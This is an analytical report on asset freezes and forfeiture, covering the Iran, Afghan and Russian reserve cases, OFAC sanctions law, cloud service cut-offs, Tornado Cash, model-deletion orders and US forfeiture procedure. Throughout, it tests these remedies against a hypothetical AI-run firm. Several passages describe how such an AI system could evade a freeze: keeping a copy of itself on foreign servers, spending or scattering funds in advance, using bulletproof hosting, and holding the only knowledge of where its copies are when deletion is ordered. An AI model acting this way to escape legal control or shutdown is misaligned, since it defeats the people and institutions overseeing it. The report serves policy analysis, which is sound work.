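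The freeze on Iran's assets ended with the Algiers Accords of January 1981, under which Iran released the hostages and the United States unfroze most of the money. Nearly $8bn went first to an account at the Bank of England. About $3.7bn of it repaid bank loans to Iran, about $1.4bn stayed in the account to cover disputed bank claims, and Iran received about $2.9bn at once. A new tribunal in The Hague took over most American companies' claims against Iran, with a fund of Iranian money to pay the awards.

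Some of those companies had already obtained court orders against the frozen property. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, claimed about $3.4m from Iran's atomic energy agency and had attached the property of Iranian banks. The accords required the president to cancel such attachments, and in July 1981 the Supreme Court held in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* that he could. The justices called the frozen assets a "bargaining chip" for the president to use with a hostile country, and the assets would have been little use for that purpose if each creditor could seize a share.

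### Afghanistan since 2021

When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, the Afghan central bank had about $7bn at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The United States immediately refused the new rulers access. It could do this without seizing anything, because the money was already in an American account and Washington did not recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's government.

Relatives of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 had won court judgments against the Taliban, and they asked American courts to pay them from this money. In February 2022 President Biden formally blocked the reserves, set aside $3.5bn for the benefit of the Afghan people, and left the courts to decide what happened to the rest. The $3.5bn went to a new foundation in Switzerland that September. The US government's inspector general for Afghanistan reported in January 2025 that the foundation had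 paid out nothing to help Afghans.

A federal judge in New York ruled against the families in February 2023, finding that the Afghan central bank's money was immune from their claim. He added that he could not treat it as the Taliban's property without in effect recognising the Taliban as the government, which only the president may do. An appeals court upheld his ruling in August 2025. By then the United States had declined to return the money for four years, but creditors with valid judgments against the Taliban could not collect from that money either.

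### How Russia's reserves ended up on Euroclear's balance sheet

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and by 28 February the EU had barred Russia's central bank from using the reserves it kept there. Other Western governments did the same. Roughly €300bn is frozen worldwide, about two-thirds of it in Europe, according to Reuters' *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports*. About €210bn is in the EU. Liboreiro's *EU triggers emergency clause to indefinitely immobilise Russian assets* reports that in December 2025 €185bn of that was at Euroclear, a Brussels depository that holds securities for banks and governments and settles trades in them, and the other €25bn was in private banks.

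A depository's clients own the securities it keeps for them, so those securities do not appear on its own balance sheet. Valérie Urbain, who heads Euroclear, explained how the freeze changed this to the Belgian newspaper Le Soir, in an interview covered by Vedomosti's *Урбен* (2026). The Russian central bank had bought mainly short-term securities. As they matured, the issuers repaid them in cash, which Euroclear could not pass on. The cash went onto Euroclear's balance sheet, along with an equal debt to the central bank that Euroclear must one day repay. Those sums now make up more than 80% of the balance sheet.

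The EU has therefore been able to take income from the freeze without touching what Russia is owed. Euroclear earns interest on the cash and has handed over nearly €8bn of that interest to support Ukraine, according to Mediafax's *Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă*. Under an American freeze, the interest would belong to the owner of the frozen assets.

In 2024 Hungary challenged the spending of this income. 444's *Az EU bírósága elutasította a befagyasztott orosz vagyon felhasználására vonatkozó magyar keresetet* (2026) reports that the EU's General Court dismissed the case on 9 September 2026. The judges said they had no jurisdiction over a decision so closely tied to political and strategic choices in foreign policy.

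### Regulation 2025/2600

Until December 2025, the freeze on the reserves had to be renewed every six months by the same unanimous vote as the EU's other sanctions against Russia. Hungary and Slovakia had repeatedly threatened to vote against renewal, and a veto could have obliged Euroclear to pay Russia back. A peace plan drafted by the United States and Russia had also proposed using the money for the two countries' own benefit.

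The Commission proposed a way round the veto on 3 December, and the Council adopted it nine days later as Regulation 2025/2600. The regulation is based on Article 122 of the EU's treaty, an emergency clause for economic difficulties, which gives the European Parliament no vote and needs only a qualified majority in the Council (at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population). Lifting the freeze now also requires a qualified majority.

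*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the Russian central bank's assets. It also bars courts in the EU from enforcing judgments that Russia obtains elsewhere in connection with the ban. The ban ends only when Russia has stopped the war, paid Ukraine enough for reconstruction and no longer poses a serious economic risk to the EU. The Commission must review the regulation by 31 December 2026 and every year after that.

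Under these conditions, Russia keeps title to its money but can recover the use of it only by paying compensation that no court has ordered it to pay. If it never pays, the freeze could last indefinitely and deprive Russia of the money almost as completely as confiscation would.

The main legal objection is that the Council disguised a sanction as economic policy. According to Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), the regulation is primarily a foreign-policy measure and goes beyond the powers that the treaties give the EU. Sanctions require unanimity, so if this is right, the Council evaded each member state's veto. Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025), an analysis for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), calls the regulation a "legal workaround". Kreilinger is concerned about the lack of parliamentary control and that governments that opposed the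 step could respond by vetoing other decisions. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the decision should not become a precedent.

The Council answers in the regulation's preamble that money returned to Russia would probably pay for more war and more sabotage in Europe, both of which would damage the EU's economy. According to the preamble, the median member state's growth in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points a year below forecast. The Council describes the ban as temporary, reversible and limited to what is necessary. It also states that the ban does not affect ownership, because the central bank owns a claim on the institutions. The cash accumulating there belongs to the institutions and is not a sovereign asset.

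In early 2026, Russia's central bank asked the General Court to annul the regulation freezing its assets. It argues that the regulation violates its property rights, access to justice and sovereign immunity (the rule that shields a state and its property from foreign courts), and that the Council adopted it without the required unanimous vote (O'Kane, 2026, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*). In October 2026 the court allowed 12 member states, not including Belgium, to join the case on the Council's side (RAPSI, 2026, *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России*).

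The Council can hardly argue, as in Hungary's case, that foreign policy is outside the court's jurisdiction, because its defence rests entirely on the regulation being an economic measure. Kreilinger thinks that even if the court annulled the regulation, it would probably keep its effects in place. That would give considerable protection to a government that acts before its legal basis has been tested in court.

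### Why the EU borrowed instead

The Commission wanted to go further and make a "reparations loan". The EU would have borrowed the cash from Euroclear and the banks and lent it to Ukraine, which would have repaid it only once Russia had paid reparations. Russia would have kept its claim on Euroclear, so the loan would not formally have confiscated anything.

The difficulty was that Euroclear might have to pay Russia while the cash was in Ukraine. The Commission proposed that the member states guarantee up to €210bn between them. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, compared the plan to breaking into an embassy and selling the furniture, and feared that Belgium would have to repay a sum equal to a third of its annual output. He wanted more cover, protection for Euroclear against a shortage of cash, and a contribution from the other countries whose banks held Russian money. The European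 Central Bank declined to act as a backstop.

At their summit on 18 and 19 December 2025, EU leaders dropped the plan and chose to borrow €90bn on the capital markets for an interest-free loan to Ukraine. They reserved the right to use the Russian assets later, but the EU's ambassador in Kyiv said in November that adding them to the talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). That month the Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45bn in 2027, again without using the principal of the Russian assets, and 24 member states supported it (UNN, 2026, *24 EU countries supported a new €45 billion loan to Ukraine*).

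*Вести счеты* (Fenin, 2026), published in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that by early December 2026 the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged that talks on confiscation had made no progress. Nearly five years after the invasion, member states blame Russia for the war but still disagree about whether to confiscate its money.

### Retaliation against the custodian

On the day the Council adopted the regulation, the Russian central bank said it had sued Euroclear in Moscow for the loss of access to its funds and securities. Euroclear had carried out the orders of the 27 governments that froze Russia's reserves, which Russia could not easily punish.

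On 15 May 2026, after a five-month case, the Moscow Arbitration Court sat behind closed doors and awarded the bank the full 18.2 trillion roubles it had claimed, which reports convert to between €200bn and €220bn. The court allowed immediate enforcement on 26 May and issued a writ of execution on 2 June, according to *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Euroclear lost its first appeal on 16 July and its second on 22 October. Euroclear's *Update on Russian sanctioned assets* (2026) rejects the Moscow court's jurisdiction and describes the company's finances as unaffected.

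The judgment has no force in the EU, but Reuters reports that the central bank could try to seize Euroclear's assets in countries friendlier to Moscow, such as China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Euroclear asked a Belgian court in June 2026 to block enforcement, according to Landauro's *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim*. In July the Council amended its sanctions so that courts in the EU can forbid a claimant to enforce Russian judgments outside the EU, with financial penalties for disobedience. The central bank challenged that amendment on 15 September. It has also asked a Brussels court to seize documents from Euroclear's headquarters, alleging that the company helped shape the amendment. Lawyers are due to argue that request in February and March 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents*.

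Moscow courts have also awarded about $105m to the state-controlled bank Sberbank, whose case is still under appeal, and $194m to a little-known shell company, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Firm Wins $194M Lawsuit Against Euroclear in Moscow* (2026). In October 2026, Euroclear put the cost of Russia's countermeasures at €233m, about two-thirds of it legal fees, according to Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*. The €233m is a fifth of Euroclear's underlying 2025 profit of close to €1.2bn.

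The larger danger to Euroclear comes from within Europe. Urbain said in November 2026 that moving the assets to another institution without also moving what Euroclear owes Russia would bankrupt the company. Supporters of such a transfer have drafted a regulation that promises compensation for any loss, but Euroclear wants payment arrangements that it can enforce. It also holds 46 trillion euros of other clients' assets, and its managers report that investors have begun to question how safe property is in Europe. These worries gave Euroclear and Belgium, where it is based, a strong influence on what the EU could do with the money.

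### Fast to freeze, slow to take

| Country | How soon the freeze came | Sum | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Ten days after the hostage-taking, and hours after Iran said it would withdraw its money | About $12bn | Most went to Iran or its creditors in a settlement after 14 months |
| Afghanistan | At once | About $7bn in New York | Half moved to a Swiss foundation in 2022, and half stayed blocked |
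| Russia | Within four days | About €210bn in the EU | Still blocked, with nearly €8bn in interest passed on for Ukraine |

No government in these cases took ownership of all the reserves it froze. Confiscation has happened in other cases, but late, and each time the government needed a war or a new statute. The United States froze Iraq's assets when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and took about $1.7bn of them in March 2003, when it went to war with Iraq and so met IEEPA's condition of armed hostilities. In 2012 Congress passed a law that let victims of terrorism collect about $1.75bn in bonds linked to Iran's central bank. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* in 2016, more than thirty years after the embassy siege.

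The freezes also missed whatever the owner kept at home. Russia had about $640bn of reserves when it invaded Ukraine, and its finance minister said the freeze had caught about $300bn. Russia held more than 2,000 tonnes of gold in its own vaults, where no foreign custodian could block it. Its location protected it, since Iran's gold in New York had been as easy to freeze as its dollars.

The freeze, the largest in history, cut Russia off from about half of its reserves but did not stop its war in Ukraine. Russia continued to earn money from exports, and the preamble to Regulation 2025/2600 describes its growth since 2022 as robust and driven largely by military spending.

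### Where the comparison with an AI-run firm breaks down

Each of these governments was responding to an open act of hostility. Russia had invaded a neighbour, and Iran was holding American diplomats. An AI-run firm that sells software and pays its suppliers has done nothing comparable, so officials would find a freeze harder to justify and to agree on. The table shows how fast governments acted once they had decided who the enemy was. If an AI-run firm became dangerous gradually, through purchases that were each lawful, there would be no obvious moment to act.

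Central bank reserves are also unusually easy to find, because central banks publish their totals and keep large sums in their own names at a few well-known institutions. The example firm's $12m in deposits might be just as visible, but an AI system that expected a freeze could split the money up or spend it. A central bank holds reserves for years as insurance. Even so, Iran nearly moved its money in time, although its location was known and the US government needed only a morning to block it.

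Sovereign immunity, however, makes state wealth harder to confiscate. It defeated the claims against the Afghan reserves, and Russia relies on it in the General Court. A private company has no such protection, so a state with a legal ground could permanently take the example firm's money far more easily than the EU could take Russia's. The long failure to confiscate Russian reserves is therefore weak evidence about whether courts could confiscate a firm's assets after an offence is proved. It is more relevant if the example firm's member is a foreign government or a state-owned fund.

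Retaliation would be weaker too. Russia has courts that will rule for its central bank, Western property on its territory to seize, and friendly countries where it might enforce its judgments. The example firm has none of these, and its $12m deposit is too small to endanger a bank. But even a firm could create the problem Euroclear faces if it held hundreds of billions in one depository. Freezing its assets could leave the depository with a huge debt and years of litigation, and the depository's government would then have its own reasons to oppose confiscation.

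The Iranian freeze succeeded partly because there was someone to bargain with. Iran's government wanted its money back and could order the release of the hostages. The example firm's member could likewise agree to change how the firm operates in return for a licence, but a firm with no members left would have nobody to make such a deal.

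## Whether a freeze reaches contracts, prepaid compute and hired labour

The example firm has spent $16m of its $40m on cloud credits, servers abroad and advances to contractors. No bank or depository can block that money the way Euroclear blocked Russia's, so a freeze has to work indirectly. American sanctions rules treat a sanctioned company's contracts as its property and forbid Americans to carry them out. This can stop the firm from receiving much of what it has paid for, but it does not recover the money.

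### Contracts and services as property

IEEPA does not define the property that a president may block, but OFAC's regulations do. *31 CFR 588.307* (2012) gives a long list, including ships, leases, patents, insurance policies, "services of any nature whatsoever, contracts of any nature whatsoever" and any interest in such things, "present, future, or contingent". OFAC used the same wording in July 2025 in *31 CFR 528.314* (2025).

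A contingent interest depends on something that may not happen, such as a customer's right to a refund if the supplier fails to deliver. The D.C. Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that OFAC could block, or freeze, assets in which Iran had no "traditional legal interests". But the court has also ruled that people with a judgment against a sanctioned party cannot collect it from blocked property that the party does not own, because innocent owners might then pay for someone else's wrong (Sanction Law, 2025).

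If OFAC blocks the example firm by designating its foreign member, American suppliers must stop serving the firm, and American customers may pay it only into a blocked account. Its American staff need a licence to go on working, because their labour is a service to a blocked company. OFAC does not have to show that any of these contracts was connected to the conduct behind the designation.

### An unfinished order for furnaces

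In May 1989 Iraq's industry ministry ordered several furnaces from Consarc, a New Jersey manufacturer, saying they were for making artificial limbs. Judge Sentelle (1994), in *Consarc Corporation v. Iraqi Ministry*, describes how the freeze affected the order. The ministry paid $1.1m in advance. Rafidain, an Iraqi state bank, promised another $6.4m on proof of shipment and pledged that sum from its account at the Bank of New York. Shortly before shipment, the Defense Department warned that Iraq wanted the furnaces for its nuclear weapons programme, and the Commerce Department revoked the export licences. Iraq then invaded Kuwait, and on 2 August 1990 President George H. W. Bush froze Iraq's property.

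OFAC licensed Consarc to sue but not to collect. Neither Iraqi defendant appeared, and the trial court awarded Consarc the pledged $6.4m plus $61m in damages, $55m of it punitive. The appeals court reversed the award of the pledged money. The pledge was due to lapse in February 1991, when Rafidain would have regained the use of the $6.4m, and that contingent interest was enough to bring the money under the freeze. Consarc was left with an ordinary creditor's claim against Iraq.

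Consarc kept the $1.1m advance, but only because OFAC had appealed too late on that point. OFAC then pursued the furnaces Iraq had ordered. Consarc had sold one to a Japanese company for $1.7m and still had another. In the second appeal, Sentelle (1995) ruled in *Consarc Corp. v. U.S. Treasury Dep't* that the unsold furnace and the proceeds of the other must stay blocked until Consarc put Iraq's advance into a blocked account. Iraq no longer had an interest in the advance, but it still had one in the undelivered furnaces.

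A different appeals court had protected a supplier's advance in 1992. OFAC wanted to block an Iraqi agency's down payment for pipe-making equipment, although the money was already in the American seller's bank account. In *Centrifugal Casting Machine Co. v. American Bank & Trust Co*, Judge Seymour (1992) ruled against the government because Iraq's remaining interest in the money was too weak. According to a research note published with the opinion, as of December 2020 this appeared to be the only published appeals ruling to refuse, on that ground, to let OFAC block property held by an American.

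Both Consarc rulings relied on the principle that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that principle in 2024, so a supplier in Consarc's position might do better today. The cases still suggest that if a freeze interrupts a contract, the supplier has a good chance of keeping money it has already received and the customer loses the use of whatever it has not yet received.

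### Prepaid balances and running services

If OFAC blocks the example firm, an American cloud provider must stop providing the service covered by the firm's $9m of credits and must not refund the unused credits to the firm. The firm keeps legal title to the credits, but they might lapse during the freeze if the contract gives them an expiry date, whereas blocked bank deposits earn interest.

Paying in advance gave Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, little protection in July 2025. According to S&P Global, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara's refinery at Vadinar on 18 July. The main reason was the Russian oil company Rosneft's 49.13% stake in Nayara. That stake alone would not have met the American 50 percent rule, but the EU did not need such a rule because it listed Nayara itself. Microsoft stopped its services to Nayara on 22 July, according to Reuters sources cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft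 Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

Nayara said it had lost access to its own data as well as Microsoft's products, although its licences were "fully paid-up", as PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports. It moved to an Indian provider, Rediff, and asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order restoring the service. Nayara argued that Microsoft had breached its contract by acting on its own reading of the EU sanctions. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the service two days later, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025).

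Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025) reports that Nayara withdrew its petition and that the court left it free to return to court, so no judge decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to stop its services. Nayara nevertheless described the outcome as a ruling in its favour. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Microsoft said it was still discussing "service continuity" with the EU.

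The interruption began four days after the listing and lasted about eight days. Microsoft could act quickly because it controlled the service and needed no court order. Nayara got the service back almost as quickly, but it had a court outside the EU ready to hear its case and owned about 8% of India's refining capacity. The example firm would probably have neither advantage.

Cutting off a cloud service, or software that an American company supplies by subscription, could disrupt an AI-run firm more than a refinery. If the AI system that makes the firm's decisions runs on the provider's machines, or relies on a model the firm rents from an AI company, the freeze also stops the firm's decision-making. The system could guard against this by keeping a working copy of itself on the firm's servers abroad, provided that it runs on a model the firm can copy.

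### Designating the host

Bulletproof hosting companies sell servers designed to help criminals avoid detection and resist law enforcement, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned one of them, Zservers, in February 2025 for serving the ransomware group LockBit. On 1 July 2025 OFAC sanctioned the Russian company Aeza Group, two affiliates and four of its leaders. Aeza's customers included ransomware groups, sellers of password-stealing software and an online drug market, according to Kyiv Independent's *US sanctions Russian IT company Aeza Group over ransomware operations*.

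The designation did not stop Aeza's machines. Silent Push, a security company, found that Aeza afterwards moved infrastructure to a network with a different identifying number. Anyone blocking Aeza by network number would have had to find the new one. Silent Push sells data on such hosts, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but other researchers can check the move in public routing records.

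A firm run by an AI system could rent from a bulletproof host like this one if American providers cut it off, but probably only on a small scale. A ransomware group may need only a handful of servers, whereas training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building with a large power supply, and a company that owns such a building has more to lose from sanctions. The firm might therefore be able to keep its existing system running on a bulletproof host but not train a better one.

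### Code that nobody owns

In 2024 an appeals court found an exception to OFAC's wide definition. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that conceals where cryptocurrency has come from. A user deposits, for example, 100 ether into a shared pool and receives a secret password, which can later be used to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. If many people are using the pool, an observer cannot easily match the withdrawal to the deposit. OFAC designated Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it, and six users sued.

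The programs were "smart contracts", which carry out transactions automatically when a user sends them an instruction. The developers could at first change the pools' code, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, making at least 20 of the programs immutable. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, held that OFAC could not block these 20 because property has to be capable of being owned, and nobody could alter or remove the programs or exclude anyone else from using them.

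The Treasury then relied on its regulations, which cover contracts and services "of any nature". Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and that there was no one on the immutable code's side to make an agreement. The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner, who can unplug it. He also reasoned that the code was a tool for providing a service rather than a service itself, quoting a dictionary definition of services as "human effort, such as labor, skill, or advice".

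The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to CryptoSlate's *Prosecutors push to put crypto founder back in court*, but prosecutors continued their case against one of its developers, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges, according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). A retrial on those charges is due in April 2027, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash founder's retrial delayed to April 2027*, while the judge considers his request for an acquittal. The government could prosecute a developer even when it could not block the code, but if an AI system had written the code by itself, there would be no developer to prosecute.

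*Van Loon* changes little for most AI-run firms. A firm can change, delete or sell its own software and keep others away from it, so the software is property by Willett's test. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that code its makers can still upgrade may fall within OFAC's power. To gain the ruling's protection, an AI system would have to give up control of its program permanently, and the program could then no longer adapt to new circumstances. The ruling also supports a freeze on cloud credits. Willett accepted that people can own rights in contracts and services, such as a client's right to a lawyer's work, and prepaid compute is a similar right.

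The definition of services as human effort could matter more. The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but if other courts adopted the definition, work done by an AI system might not count as a service under the sanctions rules. A freeze would still reach a firm's agreement to supply that work, because the agreement is a contract. The definition would leave a gap only where an AI system did useful work for someone without an agreement.

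Willett also observed that the designation had not stopped the programs. Anyone with an internet connection, including the North Korean hackers, could still use them. The code would have kept running even if the government had won the case.

### Money already spent

No court or government can return compute the firm has used or hours a contractor has worked. Only what that compute and labour produced remains: trained models, code, data, equipment and goodwill, meaning customers' readiness to keep buying from the firm. The sanctions definition includes copyrights and goods, so after a designation no American could license the firm's model or buy its machines. The firm could still use both itself. Its goodwill would be harder to keep, because customers who cannot lawfully pay the firm will look for another supplier.

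A freeze makes later transfers void but does not affect earlier ones. To reverse those, someone would have to use fraudulent transfer law, which protects creditors when a debtor gives away money that it needs to pay them. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankruptcy trustee recover payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Regardless of intent, the trustee can also recover payments for which the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" if the debtor was insolvent at the time, or if the payment left it insolvent or with too little capital. State laws, including Delaware's, give creditors similar rights outside bankruptcy, usually for four years.

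A contractor who acted in good faith can keep a payment up to the value of what he supplied. If the firm paid $50,000 for work worth $50,000, the trustee recovers nothing, even if the firm spent the money to keep it from creditors. If an insolvent firm paid $500,000 for the same work, the trustee could recover $450,000. Ordinary spending at market prices is therefore almost immune from recovery, and an AI system would build up most of its position through such spending.

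The example firm is also solvent, and it may have no unpaid creditors. A government could use this law only if the firm owed it something, such as tax, a fine or a court judgment. If there is proof of intent, state law also protects people whose claims arose after the payment, so it could apply to a firm that gave its money away because it expected a fine.

Gifts between companies are easier to reverse than purchases. Suppose the AI system moved $5m from the example firm to a second LLC that it also ran, and the firm received nothing in return. A court would not have to decide whether software can intend to cheat anyone, because courts usually infer a debtor's intent from outward signs, such as a payment to an insider, concealment, or a transfer just before a lawsuit. It would be difficult to show that the second LLC was an insider. The statutes list owners, managers and affiliates, and two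 companies with unrelated owners and the same AI system do not clearly fit. The lists are not exhaustive, though, and a judge could extend them.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has sometimes made companies destroy what they built with data they should not have had. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the models it had developed from users' pictures, along with the pictures it had kept from deactivated accounts. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the idea to the commission's earlier case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The reasoning is that a model keeps the benefit of its training data after the data is deleted.

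Deletion is one of the few remedies that reach what a company has made with compute it has already used. It gives the state no assets, but it removes an advantage that a freeze or a fine would leave in place. It needs a legal ground, which so far has been a fault in how the company obtained or used its data. If the example firm trained a model on data it had lawfully bought, the FTC would lack that ground.

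The remedy can also be slow. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai three million users' photos to train facial-recognition models. Twelve years later, in March 2026, the FTC settled with OkCupid, and Clarifai then deleted the photos and the models, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing and that the settlement imposed no fine.

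The reliability of a certificate depends on who signs it. A human executive who lies to the FTC risks prosecution. In the example firm, the AI system would have the information about where the copies were, but the human member had taken no part in running the business and could not check it. If the model to be deleted were the system that ran the firm, the order would in effect require the system to shut itself down.

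American regulators have become less willing to order deletion. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called deletion one of the "more extreme measures" but did not rule it out, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Three months earlier, the FTC had set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool wrote customer reviews, concluding that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, as Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports.

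### The example firm's $16m, line by line

Suppose the firm's cloud provider and contractors are all American, a foreign company runs the building that houses its servers, and the contractors have done half the work they were paid for. The table shows what happens on the day OFAC blocks the firm.

| Item | Stopped | Possibly recoverable | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits, $9m | $9m | A refund, if the contract allows one | Nothing yet |
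| Servers abroad, $5m | Nothing, unless the building's operator cooperates | Resale value, with help from a local court | Value lost as the machines age |
| Advances to contractors, $2m | $1m of unfinished work | Repayment for that work | $1m of finished work |

The $9m of credits is the easiest to stop, but also the easiest to use up before a freeze. At an assumed price of $3 per AI chip-hour, it buys three million hours. If the firm could rent 10,000 chips at once, it would use up the credits in twelve and a half days, whereas OFAC's recent investigations have taken six to eight months. By then the firm would have used the credits to train a model. If the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, were still on the provider's disks, the provider could lock the firm out of them, as Microsoft did with Nayara's data, but the firm would lose the model only if it had no copy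 elsewhere.

If the credits are still unused, any refund would go into a blocked account in the firm's name.

Legally, the freeze also covers the $5m of servers, because the LLC that controls them is an American company. But the LLC is itself the company under sanctions, and its AI system has the passwords. An American data-centre operator would have to disconnect the machines. A foreign one could leave them running, and might accept some of the firm's $4m in bitcoin as rent. The servers would then lose value during the freeze, but the firm would still have the use of them unless that country's courts intervened.

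Of the $2m advanced to contractors, $1m has paid for finished work. The contractors gave fair value for that money by delivering code or designs, which the firm now has. They still hold the other $1m, and under the 1992 ruling on the pipe-making equipment they have a good argument that it belongs to them. The firm has a right to the unfinished work or to repayment, but the freeze stops it from using that right. Contractors outside American jurisdiction could finish the work and take new orders if they were willing to risk being sanctioned themselves.

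On these assumptions, the freeze would stop $10m of the $16m. Adding the $20m in bank deposits and stablecoins brings the total to $30m of the firm's $40m. The rest would be $4m in bitcoin, $5m of working servers and $1m of finished work. If the firm had used up its credits and received all its contractors' work before the designation, the freeze would stop only $20m.

The $40m also leaves out what the firm spent earlier. At $6m a month, it would have paid $72m in the year before the freeze, nearly all of it to suppliers who gave fair value and can keep the money. The table does not include the models, data and customers the firm gained in return.

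## How civil and criminal forfeiture work

An American freeze would block about $30m of the example firm's $40m, but the firm would still own all of it. To take the money permanently, a government needs forfeiture, which transfers title to the state because of the property's link to an offence. A fine is also permanent, but it is a debt that a convicted person can pay from any source, and the court sets the amount to suit the offence. Forfeiture takes a particular asset, whatever it is worth, and the state can often obtain forfeiture without convicting anyone.

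### Suing the property

In 1827 the US Supreme Court decided the case of the *Palmyra*, an armed ship that the American navy had captured on suspicion of piracy. Its defenders argued that the government could not forfeit it until a court had convicted somebody. Justice Joseph Story rejected this, writing that "the thing is here primarily considered as the offender". Other cases also named property as the defendant, including *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828 and a 1941 case against 11¼ dozen packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness.

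These were actions in rem, cases against things. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law does not blame the wine, despite the case titles. Such a case gives the court authority to decide who gets the casks when their owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in them, including people who never came to court. A government can therefore use the procedure against AI-controlled wealth without finding out who is behind an LLC or a wallet. It needs property that the court can reach and evidence linking that property to an offence.

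### Three American routes

In an administrative forfeiture, the agency that seized the property also declares it forfeited if nobody objects. If an owner files a claim, the agency has to hand the case to federal prosecutors, as *Initiation of Civil Forfeiture Proceedings* explains. Property worth more than $500,000, other than cash and similar instruments, has to go before a judge even if nobody objects, so the agency could not take the example firm's $12m in deposits this way.

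Civil judicial forfeiture is the modern version of the case against the casks. Prosecutors sue the property in federal court, and anyone who claims to own it can defend it.

Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted defendant's sentence. The jury must find the defendant guilty beyond reasonable doubt, but prosecutors need only show that the property was more likely than not linked to the crime. If the defendant has spent, hidden or moved that property, the court can order forfeiture of other property of the same value. Prosecutors can also pursue property that the defendant has passed to someone else, unless that person paid for it and had no reason to suspect its origin.

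The developers of Samourai Wallet, a program that obscured the origin of bitcoin payments, gave up property in this way. After pleading guilty, they agreed in November 2025 to transfer 57.55 bitcoin, then worth $6.37m, to the government, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Did DOJ Prosecutors Violate Trump's Executive Order*. They had the keys needed to transfer the bitcoin, and they had a reason to do so because they were awaiting sentencing.

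An AI system cannot be a defendant, but the example firm can. American law holds a company guilty of crimes that its employees and agents commit in the course of their work, but it is doubtful whether software counts as an agent. Civil forfeiture avoids part of this problem because it requires no conviction, though prosecutors must still prove that an offence took place.

### The civil timetable

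Federal agents usually begin with a seizure warrant, which a judge can issue without hearing from the owner. A bank that receives one hands over the money, so a seizure stops the firm's spending about as quickly as a freeze does. After that, the deadlines in 18 U.S.C. § 983 determine how fast the case moves.

| Step | Deadline | If someone misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency notifies people with an interest in the property | 60 days after the seizure, or 90 if state or local police made it | The agency returns the property, but the government may start again |
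| The owner files a claim with the agency | The date in the notice, at least 35 days after mailing | The agency declares the property forfeited |
| Prosecutors file a complaint in court, or obtain an indictment that covers the property | 90 days after the claim | The government releases the property and loses civil forfeiture for that offence |
| The owner files a claim in court | 30 days after receiving the complaint | The court can give the government judgment by default |
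| The owner answers the complaint | 20 days after the court claim | The same |

If each side uses all its time and nobody obtains an extension, about six months pass between the seizure and the complaint (60, 35 and 90 days). The government holds the property throughout. A supervisor can extend the notice period by 30 days if notice might, for example, lead someone to destroy evidence, and a court can then extend it further, 60 days at a time. In larger cases prosecutors often skip the administrative steps and go straight to court.

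At trial the government has to show that its case is more likely true than not, and it may use evidence it gathered after filing the complaint. A contested case can take years. An innocent owner, meaning one who did not know of the offence or tried to stop it, can keep the property but has to prove innocence.

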